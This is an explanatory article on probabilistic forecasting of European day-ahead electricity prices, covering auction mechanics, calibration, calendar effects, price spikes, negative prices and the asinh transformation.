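# Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting: Calibrating Hourly Price Distributions and Using Load Forecasts

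## How hourly electricity prices are set and what a probabilistic forecast says

Electricity price forecasting predicts wholesale prices, which generators, suppliers, traders and large consumers pay or charge one another for electricity. It became a research field in the early 1990s, when the United Kingdom and Scandinavia opened their government-run power monopolies to competition. Most published forecasts are point forecasts, which give a single number, such as a price of 60 euros per megawatt-hour (EUR/MWh) between 18:00 and 19:00 tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every range of possible prices. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), a review by Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, put interval and distribution forecasts at no more than 15% of the articles on the subject.

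### Why every hour has its own price

Electricity prices can spike or fall below zero within a single day because electricity is hard to store efficiently. Anyone who expects wheat to cost more next month can buy it now and store it. If enough people do so, the two prices move closer until the gap roughly covers the cost of storage. Electricity generation, however, has to match consumption from moment to moment, and batteries and pumped hydro plants can shift only a small part of a day's supply. A megawatt-hour at 3:00 and a megawatt-hour at 19:00 are therefore almost separate goods, each with its own demand and its own available plants. According to *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025), this lack of efficient storage makes short-term prices sensitive to weather, outages and network limits.

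### The day-ahead auction

In most of Europe the main market is the day-ahead market, an auction that closes at noon on the day before delivery. For each delivery period of the next day, bidders state how much they would buy or sell and at what price. The sell offers, sorted from cheapest to most expensive, form the supply curve, also known as the merit order, and the buy bids, sorted from highest to lowest, form the demand curve. The two curves cross at the market clearing price, and every successful bidder trades at that price, including sellers who would have accepted less.

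In a hypothetical hour, wind and solar farms offer 30 gigawatts (GW) at about zero, coal plants offer 15 GW at 70 EUR/MWh, and gas plants offer 20 GW at 85 EUR/MWh. Buyers want 50 GW at almost any price. Renewables and coal cover 45 GW, so gas has to supply the last 5 GW, and all the electricity trades at 85 EUR/MWh. If wind and solar farms offer 36 GW instead, renewables and coal cover all 50 GW and the price drops to 70 EUR/MWh.

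The 50 GW in this example is the load, the region's electricity demand. European law defines load as generation plus imports, minus exports and power sent to storage. The residual load is load minus wind and solar generation, the part that other plants must supply. It is 20 GW in the first case and 14 GW in the second.

The gas plants' 85 EUR/MWh is not arbitrary. Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026), in *EnergyBench*, a live comparison of forecasting models for European power markets, estimate the fuel and carbon cost of a gas plant as

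cost = gas price / 0.52 + 0.37 × carbon price,

where 0.52 is the plant's efficiency and 0.37 the tonnes of carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour of electricity. With gas at 30 EUR/MWh and carbon allowances at 75 euros a tonne, the result is about 85. Fuel and carbon prices thus move whole stretches of the supply curve up or down.

Europe's national markets clear together in the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), so the real auction is more complex than two crossing lines. *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?* describes the process and is published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The power exchanges submit bids, the grid operators submit network limits, and an algorithm called Euphemia searches for the prices and cross-border flows that give the largest total gain from trade over the whole day. It returns a price for each period in each bidding zone, an area within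 which participants can trade without reserving network capacity. A zone is often a country, though Germany shares one with Luxembourg and Denmark has two.

All the prices for the next day come out at the same time, so a model that uses the 15:00 price to predict the 16:00 price of the same day relies on a number that no bidder has. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* therefore treats the day's prices as a single random vector with one component for each of the 24 hours, as does *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework* (2025), a study of the Nordic market.

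### Intraday and balancing prices

After the day-ahead auction closes, participants can still correct their positions on the intraday market. For example, a wind farm whose expected output has fallen overnight can buy back the power it will not produce. The intraday market runs until shortly before delivery, through further auctions and continuous trading. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* reports that most continuous trading happens in the last three or four hours. The grid operator corrects any remaining mismatch in the balancing market by ordering plants to raise or lower their output. Balancing prices reflect the cost of these last-minute corrections and are more volatile than day-ahead or intraday prices.

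The day-ahead auction is the largest of these short-term markets by volume. In October 2025, the EPEX SPOT exchange handled 57.9 terawatt-hours of day-ahead trades and 21.1 of intraday trades, according to its parent company, EEX Group (2025). Most forecasting research also concerns the day-ahead price, and from here on "price" means the day-ahead price unless another market is named.

Electricity markets differ between continents, as does the meaning of "spot price", which usually refers to the day-ahead price in Europe and the real-time price in North America. North American system operators run pools in which generators submit offers, the operator predicts demand, and each node of the network often gets its own price. Australia's main market sets a price in each of five regions every five minutes, and generators can revise their offers until dispatch, as *Do LLM-derived text features improve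 electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) describes. Accuracy figures from Australia and the European day-ahead market are not comparable, because a forecaster in Australia can update every few minutes while a European day-ahead forecaster can forecast only once a day.

### What "hourly" has meant since October 2025

For most of its history, the European auction set one price per hour. On 30 September 2025 it switched to quarter-hours, for delivery from 1 October, and the first results had 96 prices instead of 24 (EPEX SPOT, 2025). Ireland kept half-hour periods, and the separate auctions in Great Britain and Switzerland were not part of the switch. SDAC (2025), the joint project of exchanges and grid operators, attributed the switch to changes in wind and solar output within the hour and to EU rules that already required grid operators to settle imbalances by the quarter-hour.

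Most exchanges still accept hourly bids, though the Spanish and Portuguese one does not. Hourly prices are now only averages of quarter-hour prices. EPEX SPOT publishes a 60-minute index, which its *15-minute products in Market Coupling* defines as the arithmetic mean of the four quarter-hour prices. The auction therefore set hourly prices directly in September 2025, but those for November 2025 were calculated afterwards from the quarter-hour prices.

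The difference between quarter-hourly and hourly prices matters most when prices change quickly. On a sunny morning, the four quarters might clear at 90, 70, 50 and 30 EUR/MWh, giving an hourly price of 60 EUR/MWh that matches none of them. A forecaster also cannot calculate the hour's uncertainty by averaging the uncertainty of its quarters, because errors in the four quarters partly cancel unless they all move together. The hourly average is therefore usually less uncertain than a single quarter.

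Research has been slower than the market to switch to quarter-hourly prices. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, test models on German, Polish and Spanish prices from 2021 to 2025 and average all quarter-hourly data to hours. Only the last three months of their test period come after the market's switch. Genov and colleagues forecast the quarter-hours themselves, 96 values a day, or 92 and 100 on the days when the clocks change. But their live record began in October 2026 and covers about a month.

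### What a forecaster knows at noon

Suppose a forecaster is predicting Wednesday's prices. The auction closes at 12:00 on Tuesday, a time known as gate closure. The first delivery period is then about 12 hours away and the last about 36, or somewhat more if the forecaster finishes earlier that morning. The table shows when the main information becomes public. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013), which governs the publication of power market data, and the details of French and German practice come from Genov and colleagues.

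| When | What becomes public | In time for the bid? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, early afternoon | Auction prices for all of Tuesday | Yes |
| Monday evening | Closing prices for gas, coal and carbon | Yes |
| Tuesday, by 10:00 | Grid operators' load forecast for Wednesday | Yes |
| Tuesday, by 11:00 | Cross-border capacity on offer in the auction | Yes |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | Gate closure | |
| Tuesday, about 13:00 | Auction prices for all of Wednesday | No |
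| Tuesday, 16:15 | French grid operator's wind and solar forecast | No |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | German grid operators' wind and solar forecasts (also the EU deadline) | No |

Forecasters call every input other than past prices an exogenous variable. The usual ones are load forecasts, wind and solar forecasts, and fuel prices. A forecast for Wednesday uses Monday's fuel prices, because Tuesday's trading in gas and carbon has not closed by noon.

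Lipiecki and Weron take the official forecasts from ENTSO-E's public data platform, reasoning that bidders typically have load and renewable forecasts when they bid. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) uses the same source. Genov and colleagues object that the platform's wind and solar forecasts may appear as late as 18:00, six hours after bidding closes. Bidders do have earlier forecasts, since some grid operators, including the Belgian one, publish theirs before noon, and *A Multivariate Dependence Analysis for Electricity Prices, Demand and Renewable Energy Sources* (2022) uses data that were available at 8:00. But these are not the forecasts in the public archive. A late-afternoon forecast can use newer weather simulations, so a historical test that includes it may make a price model look better than it would have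 been at noon.

EnergyBench freezes its inputs at 11:30, when the latest admissible runs of the American and European global weather models date from midnight UTC. The official load forecast is less of a problem because the law requires it to be published two hours before gate closure. But grid operators must also update it when there are significant changes, so the archived figure may not be the one a bidder saw.

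At noon, the main unknown is the other bids. Wednesday's day-ahead price depends on the wind forecasts that bidders have on Tuesday morning, not on Wednesday's actual wind. Errors in those forecasts affect prices later, in the intraday and balancing markets. The day-ahead forecaster has to guess what other bidders expect, which plants they think will run and how they will price them. Some information about plant availability is public, because owners must report when 100 megawatts or more of a generating unit becomes unavailable. But they have an hour to do so, so a plant that fails at 11:30 can change the bids before the outage is made public.

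### One hour as a distribution

Since the bids are unknown, a single number promises more than anyone can deliver. A predictive distribution states the uncertainty openly. Take an invented forecast for Wednesday, 18:00 to 19:00:

| Probability that the price is at or below the value | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (EUR/MWh) | 28 | 47 | 60 | 76 | 110 |

Each price in the second row is a quantile, meaning that the actual price should fall at or below it with the stated probability. If F(x) is the probability that the price is at or below x, the quantile q(τ) is the price for which F(q(τ)) = τ. The 50% quantile is the median, here 60. Five quantiles describe the distribution only roughly. EnergyBench requires nine from its models, and many studies use 99, which comes close to the full distribution.

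Two quantiles form a prediction interval. O'Connor and colleagues write it as the range from q(α) to q(1 − α), which should contain the price with probability 1 − 2α. With α = 0.05, the forecast above has a 90% interval from 28 to 110 EUR/MWh, which extends 32 euros below the median of 60 and 50 euros above it. A point forecast of 60 with a symmetric margin would miss the greater spread towards high prices, and expensive evenings are often the ones that matter.

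The interval does not describe prices in the remaining 10% of cases. The forecast gives a one-in-twenty chance of a price above 110, but the table does not show whether such a price is more likely to be near 115 or near 900. A user needs higher quantiles to tell, and these are harder to estimate because the data contain few hours with such high prices.

Separate distributions for each hour also don't show how prices in different hours depend on each other. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* gives an example from Germany, where some renewable producers lost subsidy if the price stayed negative for six hours in a row. Suppose each of six hours has a 30% chance of a negative price. The chance that all six are negative is under 0.1% if the hours are independent but 30% if they always move together, and the six hourly forecasts are the same in both cases. To estimate this chance, forecasters simulate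 many complete price paths for the day and count how many contain six negative hours in a row.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is one of two properties that determine how good a forecast distribution is. A distribution is calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecast probabilities imply. Out of 1,000 hours with a 90% interval, about 900 prices should fall inside the interval, about 50 below it and about 50 above it. The share that falls inside is called the coverage. If only 750 prices fall inside, the intervals are too narrow, and anyone relying on them has been taking more risk than the forecast probabilities implied. A single hour proves very little, so a price of 130 on Wednesday evening would not refute the forecast above, which gave prices over 110 a 5% probability.

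Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is, regardless of the outcome. Calibration is easy to achieve alone. A forecaster could issue the distribution of last year's 18:00 prices every evening and be well calibrated as long as this year resembles the last, but the forecast would be of little use because it would be the same for a stormy evening and a still one. Sharpness alone is even easier, since anyone can announce an interval from 59 to 61. Forecasters usually aim for the sharpest distribution that remains calibrated. Checking whether a model achieves this requires proper scores and tests, partly because good coverage over a year can hide bad coverage at particular hours.

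### Who uses the forecasts

Generators have little need for price forecasts if their plants can start quickly and cheaply. The owner of a plant that costs 76 EUR/MWh to run can offer at 76 and let the auction decide. Forecasts matter more for plants that are slow and expensive to start, because their owners have to judge whether running for several hours will cover the total cost. A price distribution helps them because it can give a one-in-four chance of a price above 76 even when the median is 60, which on its own would suggest leaving the plant off. Factories that can move consumption to another hour also have to compare prices across hours, but as buyers.

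Traders use forecasts to decide how much to buy or sell day-ahead and how much to leave for the intraday market. Battery operators depend on forecasts more directly, because they earn their income by charging in cheap hours and discharging in expensive ones, and they have to choose those hours before seeing the prices. They can use quantiles directly as bid prices. An offer to sell at 28 EUR/MWh, the 5% quantile of the invented hour, should succeed 95% of the time, and the battery receives the clearing price even when it is above 28. An offer at 110 should succeed 5% of the time. Lipiecki and Weron compare bids of this kind with "unlimited" bids, which are accepted at any price.

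*Forecasting Electricity Prices* cites a rough estimate from 2015 that a utility with a peak load of 5 GW saves about 1.5 million dollars a year by improving its day-ahead demand forecasts by 1%, and twice that if it also uses price forecasts. Battery operators may eventually be able to bid day-ahead without a detailed forecast. ENTSO-E expects the European auction to accept a new "storage order" in late 2027, which would let operators leave the choice of charging and discharging hours to the auction algorithm. They would still have to decide how much capacity to keep back for the intraday market.

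## Calendar patterns, spikes and regime changes in hourly prices

### The shape of the day, the week and the year

Hourly electricity prices vary with the time of day because load and solar output do. On a working day, load is low at night, climbs steeply in the morning and usually peaks again in the early evening. Prices used to follow much the same pattern, but solar power now lowers them in the middle of the day. Around noon in summer, solar farms can cover so much of the load that coal and gas plants no longer set the price. These plants have to increase their output again as the sun goes down.

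Monthly figures from DGS (2026), the German solar energy society, indicate how far prices fall at midday. In July 2026 the average German price was 105 EUR/MWh, but the average weighted by solar output was 52 EUR/MWh. The ratio of the weighted average to the plain average was 50%, down from 67% in July 2025. If the price were the same all day, the ratio would be 100%.

The evening price peak moves with the sunset. In the second quarter of 2025, the highest German price was 288.97 EUR/MWh, between 20:00 and 21:00 on 30 June, according to SMARD, the German energy regulator's data platform. The highest price of the whole year came between 17:00 and 18:00 on 20 January, according to SMARD's *record high for solar generation in each quarter*. That hour can be the most expensive of the day in winter but sunny and cheap in summer. Solar power also has a much weaker effect in winter, according to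 Open Energy Tracker, a website that follows Germany's energy transition. A single distribution for 17:00 to 18:00, estimated on a whole year, therefore mixes two very different situations.

Load falls at weekends because offices and many factories close, but wind and sunshine do not depend on the day of the week. Prices are therefore lower at weekends, and sunny weekends are especially prone to negative prices. The German price fell to the auction's floor of −500 EUR/MWh on Sunday, 2 July 2023.

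Public holidays resemble Sundays. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* names holidays and nights as periods when high renewable output can push prices below zero. But holidays are much harder to learn from than Sundays. Germany has nine nationwide holidays, some of which fall on a weekend, so a year of data contains 52 Sundays and only a handful of weekday holidays. These holidays also differ from one another, since 1 May is more often sunny than 26 December.

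Clock changes cause a smaller problem. One day in March has 23 hours and one in October has 25, but most models expect 24. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* fills the missing hour with the average of the hours around it and replaces the doubled hour with the average of its two values. This gives every day 24 prices, but a forecaster bidding in the real auction still has to produce 23 or 25 on those days. The change also shifts the sun relative to the clock. In spring, the midday fall in prices arrives an hour later, while people still get up and go to work at the same clock time, so for a few days yesterday's price at the same hour is a slightly worse guide.

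### How models encode the calendar

The simplest way to tell a model about the calendar is a weekday indicator, an input that equals 1 on Mondays, for example, and 0 on all other days. Its coefficient adds a fixed amount to every Monday forecast. Most models combine such indicators with lags, which are prices from earlier days. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* describes a widely used "expert" model, in which people choose the inputs by hand. For hour h of day d it has the form

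price(d, h) = β₁ × price(d − 1, h) + β₂ × price(d − 2, h) + β₃ × price(d − 7, h) + β₄ × price(d − 1, 24) + β₅ × highest price of day d − 1 + β₆ × lowest price of day d − 1 + exogenous variables + weekday terms + error.

The first three inputs are the prices at the same hour one day, two days and a week earlier. The fourth is the last price of the previous day, which is the most recent price a bidder knows.

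LEAR, the LASSO-estimated autoregressive model, selects its inputs during estimation. The LASSO penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero, so a forecaster can offer the model hundreds of inputs. The version in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* includes all 24 prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier (96 past prices) and seven weekday indicators. The one-day lag gives the most recent prices, and the seven-day lag gives prices from the same weekday. The three-day lag may help on Mondays, when it gives prices from Friday, the last working day.

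*Forecasting Electricity Prices* reports that only a dozen or two of LEAR's 247 potential inputs are relevant in practice. It also describes an analysis of 12 power markets by Florian Ziel and Rafał Weron, which found that the previous day's price at the same hour was a good predictor, as expected. The previous day's late-evening prices were also good predictors for every hour, including the morning, which surprised researchers at the time. Modellers have since added the last known price to expert models.

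In a linear model like LEAR, weekday indicators shift the forecast up or down but do not change how much weight the model gives to yesterday's prices. On a Monday, the model multiplies Sunday's prices by the same coefficients that it applies to Monday's prices on a Tuesday, and the Monday indicator corrects for the average difference. If that difference was 15 EUR/MWh in the training data and is now 40, the correction is too small. The model makes no correction for a Thursday holiday unless the modeller adds a holiday indicator, although the load forecast will reflect much of the fall in demand.

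Forecasters also have to decide whether to model the 24 hours separately or together. LEAR estimates a separate model for each hour, so every coefficient can vary over the day. This is useful because the plants that set the price vary too. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* notes that gas prices mainly affect peak hours while coal prices affect off-peak hours. However, each model is fitted to only one price per day. A neural network can instead forecast all 24 prices together, with the hours sharing most of the network's internal calculations. Data from windy days at 14:00 can then improve the forecast for 15:00, but the sharing may blur real differences between hours.

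Fitting a separate model for each period is less practical for South Australia's five-minute prices, since each day has 288 periods. Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2024), in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, number the periods from 1 to 288 and give their models this number as an input. For the linear models, they add its powers up to the sixth, which lets these models fit a curve with several bends over the day. The other calendar inputs are weekday indicators and the prices from exactly one day and one week earlier.

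### The naive benchmark

A forecast that only copies old prices already captures much of the calendar. The standard naive benchmark in electricity price forecasting follows this rule:

- On Monday, Saturday and Sunday, copy the price at the same hour a week earlier.
- On all other days, copy yesterday's price at the same hour.

Tuesday to Friday each follow a working day, so the previous day's prices are a reasonable guide. Monday follows a Sunday and Saturday follows a working day, so prices from the same day last week are a better guide for them. Saturday's prices could be used for Sunday, but demand is usually higher on Saturday.

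The benchmark has no coefficients to estimate, yet it can be hard to beat. Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared a similar copying rule with six general-purpose neural networks on prices from 2025. The copying rule had a mean absolute error of 5.8, while five of the six networks had errors between 6.6 and 10.2. For this reason, forecasters often divide a model's error by that of the naive benchmark over the same test period. A ratio above 1 means the model is worse than copying. The ratio also makes results from a calm year and a turbulent one somewhat easier to compare.

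The rule works poorly around holidays. Easter Monday 2026 (6 April) spoiled three of the benchmark's forecasts. The forecast for the holiday itself copied the prices of an ordinary Monday, and the forecasts for Tuesday 7 April and Monday 13 April copied the holiday's prices to working days. LEAR has a milder form of the same problem, because the holiday's prices enter its inputs one, two, three and seven days later.

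Sudden changes in the weather are worse for the naive forecast. The German price averaged 237.84 EUR/MWh on Wednesday 2 December 2026 and 558.05 on Thursday, according to exchange data reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Avrupa'nın bazı ülkelerinde toptan elektrik fiyatları 4 yılın zirvesini gördü*. The naive forecast used Wednesday's prices for Thursday, so it was too low by 320 EUR/MWh on average, and it then used Thursday's prices for Friday.

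### What causes a spike

A price spike is a short period of exceptionally high prices. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* reports spikes of up to a hundred times the usual price. In Europe, spikes tend to occur on cold, dark and windless evenings, when load is high and renewable output is low. Germans call such weather a *Dunkelflaute*, or dark lull. Once nearly all the ordinary plants are running, the next gigawatt has to come from rarely used plants, expensive imports or customers who agree to switch off. The supply curve is very steep at this end, so a small increase in residual load can double the price.

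During the German price peak of 20 January 2025, for example, the price between 17:00 and 18:00 was 583.40 EUR/MWh. According to SMARD, the forecasts for that hour put consumption at 69.7 gigawatt-hours and wind and solar output at about 3.4, which leaves a residual load of 66.3. The actual figures were 70.6 and 4.6, for a residual load of 66.0. Demand and weather were therefore roughly as forecast, and a forecaster with the usual load and renewable forecasts could have expected tight supply that evening. It was harder to predict whether the price would be 300, 600 or 900 EUR/MWh, because that depended on the last few offers in the auction.

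The highest German price of 2024 was 936.28 EUR/MWh, in the last quarter. Some people suspect generators of causing spikes by holding back capacity, but the energy regulator and the competition authority investigated this price and other peaks of the same winter and found no evidence of abuse.

Thursday 3 December 2026 was even more expensive. The price reached 994.19 EUR/MWh between 16:45 and 17:00, and the peak-load hours averaged 786.69, the highest since the German-Luxembourg bidding zone was created in October 2018. Anadolu Ajansı attributes the prices to cold weather and weak wind. Enkhardt (2026), in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, adds that enough short-term storage could have lowered them considerably. The 994.19 is a quarter-hour price, so it is not directly comparable with the 936.28 of 2024, which is an hourly price.

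### Three definitions of a spike

Researchers do not agree on where a spike begins, and the choice affects any claim that a model is good at predicting them.

A fixed threshold is the easiest to understand. Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German energy regulator, counted 40 hours above 300 EUR/MWh in 2025 and 41 in 2024. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated when the general price level moves. In the second quarter of 2025, German prices were above 100 EUR/MWh in 2,496 of 8,736 quarter-hours (29%). A year later they were above it in 5,168 (59%), as SMARD's *slight increase in generation and consumption* reports.

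Pan and Ezzat instead define a spike as any price below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the test period. This makes 10% of hours spikes in every period, even a calm one. The rule can be applied only once all the prices in the period are known. For Germany in 2025, it would label the 438 hours with the lowest prices as spikes. Since 573 hours had negative prices that year, some of them would count as normal.

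Cornell and colleagues use a spike threshold that adapts to recent prices. They add the 97.5% quantile of prices over the past year to the same quantile over the past month, and call any price above the sum a spike. If the yearly quantile is 200 and the monthly one 150, for example, a price above 350 counts as a spike. For negative spikes, the threshold is the average of the two 2.5% quantiles. Forecasters can use this rule in practice because it needs only past data. It uses quantiles because a rolling average would jump after every spike.

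Cornell and colleagues use the rule to clean the training data, replacing each spike with the last normal price before it. They find that this clearly improves the quantiles from 10% to 95% for most of their models. However, a model trained without extreme prices gives little indication of how high prices might go, and they place the most extreme spikes outside the scope of their forecasts. Their method is therefore better suited to users concerned with ordinary variation within the day than to those worried about a single disastrous hour.

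### Negative prices

When prices are negative, sellers pay buyers to take electricity. Open Energy Tracker attributes negative prices to inflexible generation, both conventional and renewable. Stopping and restarting a large conventional plant can cost more than paying to keep it running for a few hours. Some subsidised wind and solar plants earn money for every megawatt-hour they produce, so they gain from producing even at moderately negative prices. Others, such as many small rooftop systems, have no technical means of switching off.

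In Germany these hours have become much more common. The table's figures for 2015 and 2020 come from *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026), the 2023 count from pv magazine (2025), and the 2024 and 2025 counts from Bundesnetzagentur. The half-year figures are sums of quarterly counts from SMARD and SMARD's *net export of electricity in the first quarter*.

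| Period | Time with negative prices in Germany | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | about 1.4% |
| 2020 | | about 3.4% |
| 2023 | 301 hours | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 457 hours | 5.2% |
| 2025 | 573 hours | 6.5% |
| January to June 2025 | 389 hours | 9.0% |
| January to June 2026 | 1,178 quarter-hours (294.5 hours) | 6.8% |

The first half of 2026 therefore had about a quarter less time with negative prices than the first half of 2025. Negative prices were still frequent in July 2026, however, when DGS counted 76.5 hours of them, about 10% of the month.

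The switch to quarter-hourly prices in October 2025 complicates comparisons over time. Since then, an hour has counted as negative under the German subsidy rules if the average of its four quarter-hour prices is below zero, according to *Negative spot market price*, a page by the German grid operators. Prices of 30, 10, −5 and −15 EUR/MWh average 5, so the hour does not count as negative, although prices were below zero for half of it. With prices of 10, 5, −5 and −20 EUR/MWh, the average is −2.5 and the whole hour counts as negative.

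How far prices fall below zero has also changed. Amprion, a German grid operator, reports in its *Market Report 2026* (2026) that new arrangements in 2025 made it possible to curtail more solar plants when prices are negative. Fraunhofer ISE, a solar research institute, reports a great many hours close to 0 EUR/MWh in the first half of 2026, because more plants now have a financial reason to switch off when prices are negative. As more plants do so, prices more often stay near zero instead of falling further. In the DGS figures, the average negative price was −2.22 EUR/MWh in July 2026, compared with −9.96 in June, even though July had more negative hours.

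Deeply negative prices are still possible. The lowest German price in the second quarter of 2026 was exactly −500 EUR/MWh, and the highest was 747.10. DGS lists the high for June but gives a June minimum of −52.99, so the −500 must have occurred in April or May. Prices had never fallen below −13.31 in the first quarter, so a forecaster using only that quarter's data would have had little reason to expect −100, let alone −500.

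Spain is an even clearer example of price behavior that was absent from the historical data. It had its first negative prices in 2024, and they doubled in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A distribution built from Spanish prices up to the end of 2023 would have given negative prices a probability of zero.

### The price rise of 2021 and 2022 as a regime change

Spikes last for hours or days, whereas a regime change alters the market's usual behaviour for months or years. The most dramatic example in Europe is the price rise of 2021 and 2022, when gas became extremely expensive and Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany's daily average price on 1 September 2022 was not matched again until 3 December 2026.

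The crisis raised the average price and changed how strongly prices respond to wind and load. In the previous section's hypothetical hour, an extra 6 GW of wind and solar power pushed gas plants out of the market and lowered the price from 85 to 70 EUR/MWh. With gas at 150 EUR/MWh instead of 30, a gas plant's fuel and carbon cost is about 316 EUR/MWh. If coal plants still offer at 70, the same 6 GW would lower the price by 246 EUR/MWh instead of 15. A regression fitted before the crisis would have the wrong wind coefficient as well as the wrong price level, and its prediction intervals would be far too narrow. Open Energy Tracker reports that the long rise in the frequency of negative prices since 2015 also paused in 2021 and 2022.

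Prices returned to normal gradually. The number of German hours priced above 100 EUR/MWh fell from 4,106 in 2023 to 2,296 in 2024, according to pv magazine. Annual contracts cost an average of 122.03 EUR/MWh in 2023, while the day-ahead price averaged 78.51 EUR/MWh in 2024, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. Part of that gap may be a premium that buyers paid for certainty, but its size suggests that many traders expected the crisis to last longer.

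The market changed again in 2026. Energy-Charts' *Electricity generation 2026 half year* reports that the war in Iran kept prices from falling in spring as they usually do. SMARD puts second-quarter gas prices about 25% higher than a year earlier. Solar output also rose to a record, and Montel's *European electricity market summary Q2 2026* describes prices swinging within the same day from deeply negative at midday in much of Europe to very high in the evening in several markets. Data from the 2022 crisis are only a partial guide to this combination of expensive gas and abundant solar power, because much of today's solar capacity was added later.

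### Too few extreme prices to learn from

A model for a single hour of the day is fitted to only 364 prices if it uses 364 days of data. On average, 364 × 0.01 = 3.64 of these prices will lie below the true 1% quantile. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of this count is √(364 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.9. One forecaster could easily have two such prices and another, with equally good data, six, and their estimates of the quantile would differ considerably. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths of the estimation window, the stretch of past data on which a model is fitted.

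| Estimation window | Expected prices below the 1% quantile | Standard deviation | Chance of none at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 0.6 | 0.7 | 57% |
| 182 days | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 364 days | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| 1,456 days | 14.6 | 3.8 | almost zero |

These figures are optimistic, because extreme prices come in clusters. According to SMARD's *records for solar and wind offshore*, 35 of the 41 German hours above 300 EUR/MWh in 2024 fell in the last quarter. SMARD attributes that quarter's high prices to several dark lulls, so the 35 hours are closer to a few independent events than to 35. The last quarter of 2025 had hardly any dark lulls and only 13 hours above 300 EUR/MWh. The number of extreme prices in a window can therefore depend heavily on whether it includes one bad winter.

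One remedy is to pool all 24 hours, which gives 8,736 prices in 364 days, of which about 87 should lie below the 1% quantile. But this quantile describes a randomly chosen hour, and a forecaster learns little from sunny afternoons in May about the risk of a negative price at 19:00 in January. Pooling countries also has limited value, because coupled markets tend to have their spikes on the same days. During a single cold, windless spell on 3 December 2026, average prices were above 530 EUR/MWh in Germany, Austria, Poland and the Netherlands, and 368 in France.

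The other remedy is a longer window, but the older data may come from a market that behaved differently. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* fits LEAR on windows of 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days. For a forecast for 1 September 2022, the longest window went back to September 2018, and most of its prices were from before the crisis. The 56-day window began in July 2022 and reflected current gas prices, but it contained no winter data. Averaging forecasts from several windows is a common compromise.

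Old data can also drop out of the training window just before they become relevant again. With a 1,456-day window, 1 September 2022 dropped out at the end of August 2026. Just over three months later, German prices returned to that day's level. Keeping the old data would have preserved evidence that such prices are possible, but it would also have kept prices from a past energy crisis in the model for the four years in between. Regime-switching models try to avoid this choice by giving normal and extreme periods separate distributions, but they still need enough extreme periods to estimate the extreme distribution.

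### The asinh transformation

Extreme prices cause a second difficulty, which is that they can dominate the estimation of everything else. A regression that minimises squared errors gives an error of 500 EUR/MWh as much weight as 10,000 errors of 5 EUR/MWh. One spike can therefore distort the forecasts for ordinary days. Economists often deal with large values by taking logarithms, but negative numbers have no real logarithm. Many electricity price models use the area hyperbolic sine instead:

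asinh(x) = log(x + √(x² + 1)).

For small x the function is almost a straight line, and for large x it grows like a logarithm. It turns 1 into about 0.9, 10 into 3.0 and 100 into 5.3. Negative values give the same results with a minus sign, so -10 becomes -3.0.

Before applying it, forecasters standardise the price by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of prices from their median, divided by 0.6745 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Spikes inflate the standard deviation itself, which makes it a poor choice. In the South Australian data of Cornell and colleagues, the standard deviation in 2018 was 346 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour and the MAD only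 21. Dividing by 346 would have squeezed nearly all ordinary prices into a narrow band around zero.

Suppose the median price is 80 EUR/MWh and the adjusted MAD is 30. The table shows what happens to four prices.

| Price (EUR/MWh) | Standardised | After asinh |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | −19.3 | −3.7 |
| 110 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 380 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 994 | 30.5 | 4.1 |

The price of 994 is still the highest, but it is now about four and a half times as far from the centre as 110, down from thirty times. Unlike the spike filter of Cornell and colleagues, the transformation keeps every observation and its rank. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* reports that a newer version of LEAR with the transformation forecasts more accurately than an earlier version without it. But the newer version also uses a different estimation algorithm, so the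 improvement cannot be attributed to the transformation alone.

A forecast on the transformed scale has to be converted back to euros with the inverse function, the hyperbolic sine, and this is where something gets lost. If a model forecasts the average of the transformed price, the converted number is generally not the average price. Suppose the transformed price is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then the average of its hyperbolic sine is

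exp(σ²/2) × sinh(μ),

while simple conversion gives only sinh(μ), which corresponds to the median. With μ = 3.0 and σ = 0.5, simple conversion yields 381 EUR/MWh in the example above, but the true average is about 421. The forecast is 40 euros too low in exactly the kind of hour in which spikes occur. Michał Narajewski and Florian Ziel proposed a more accurate conversion in 2020.

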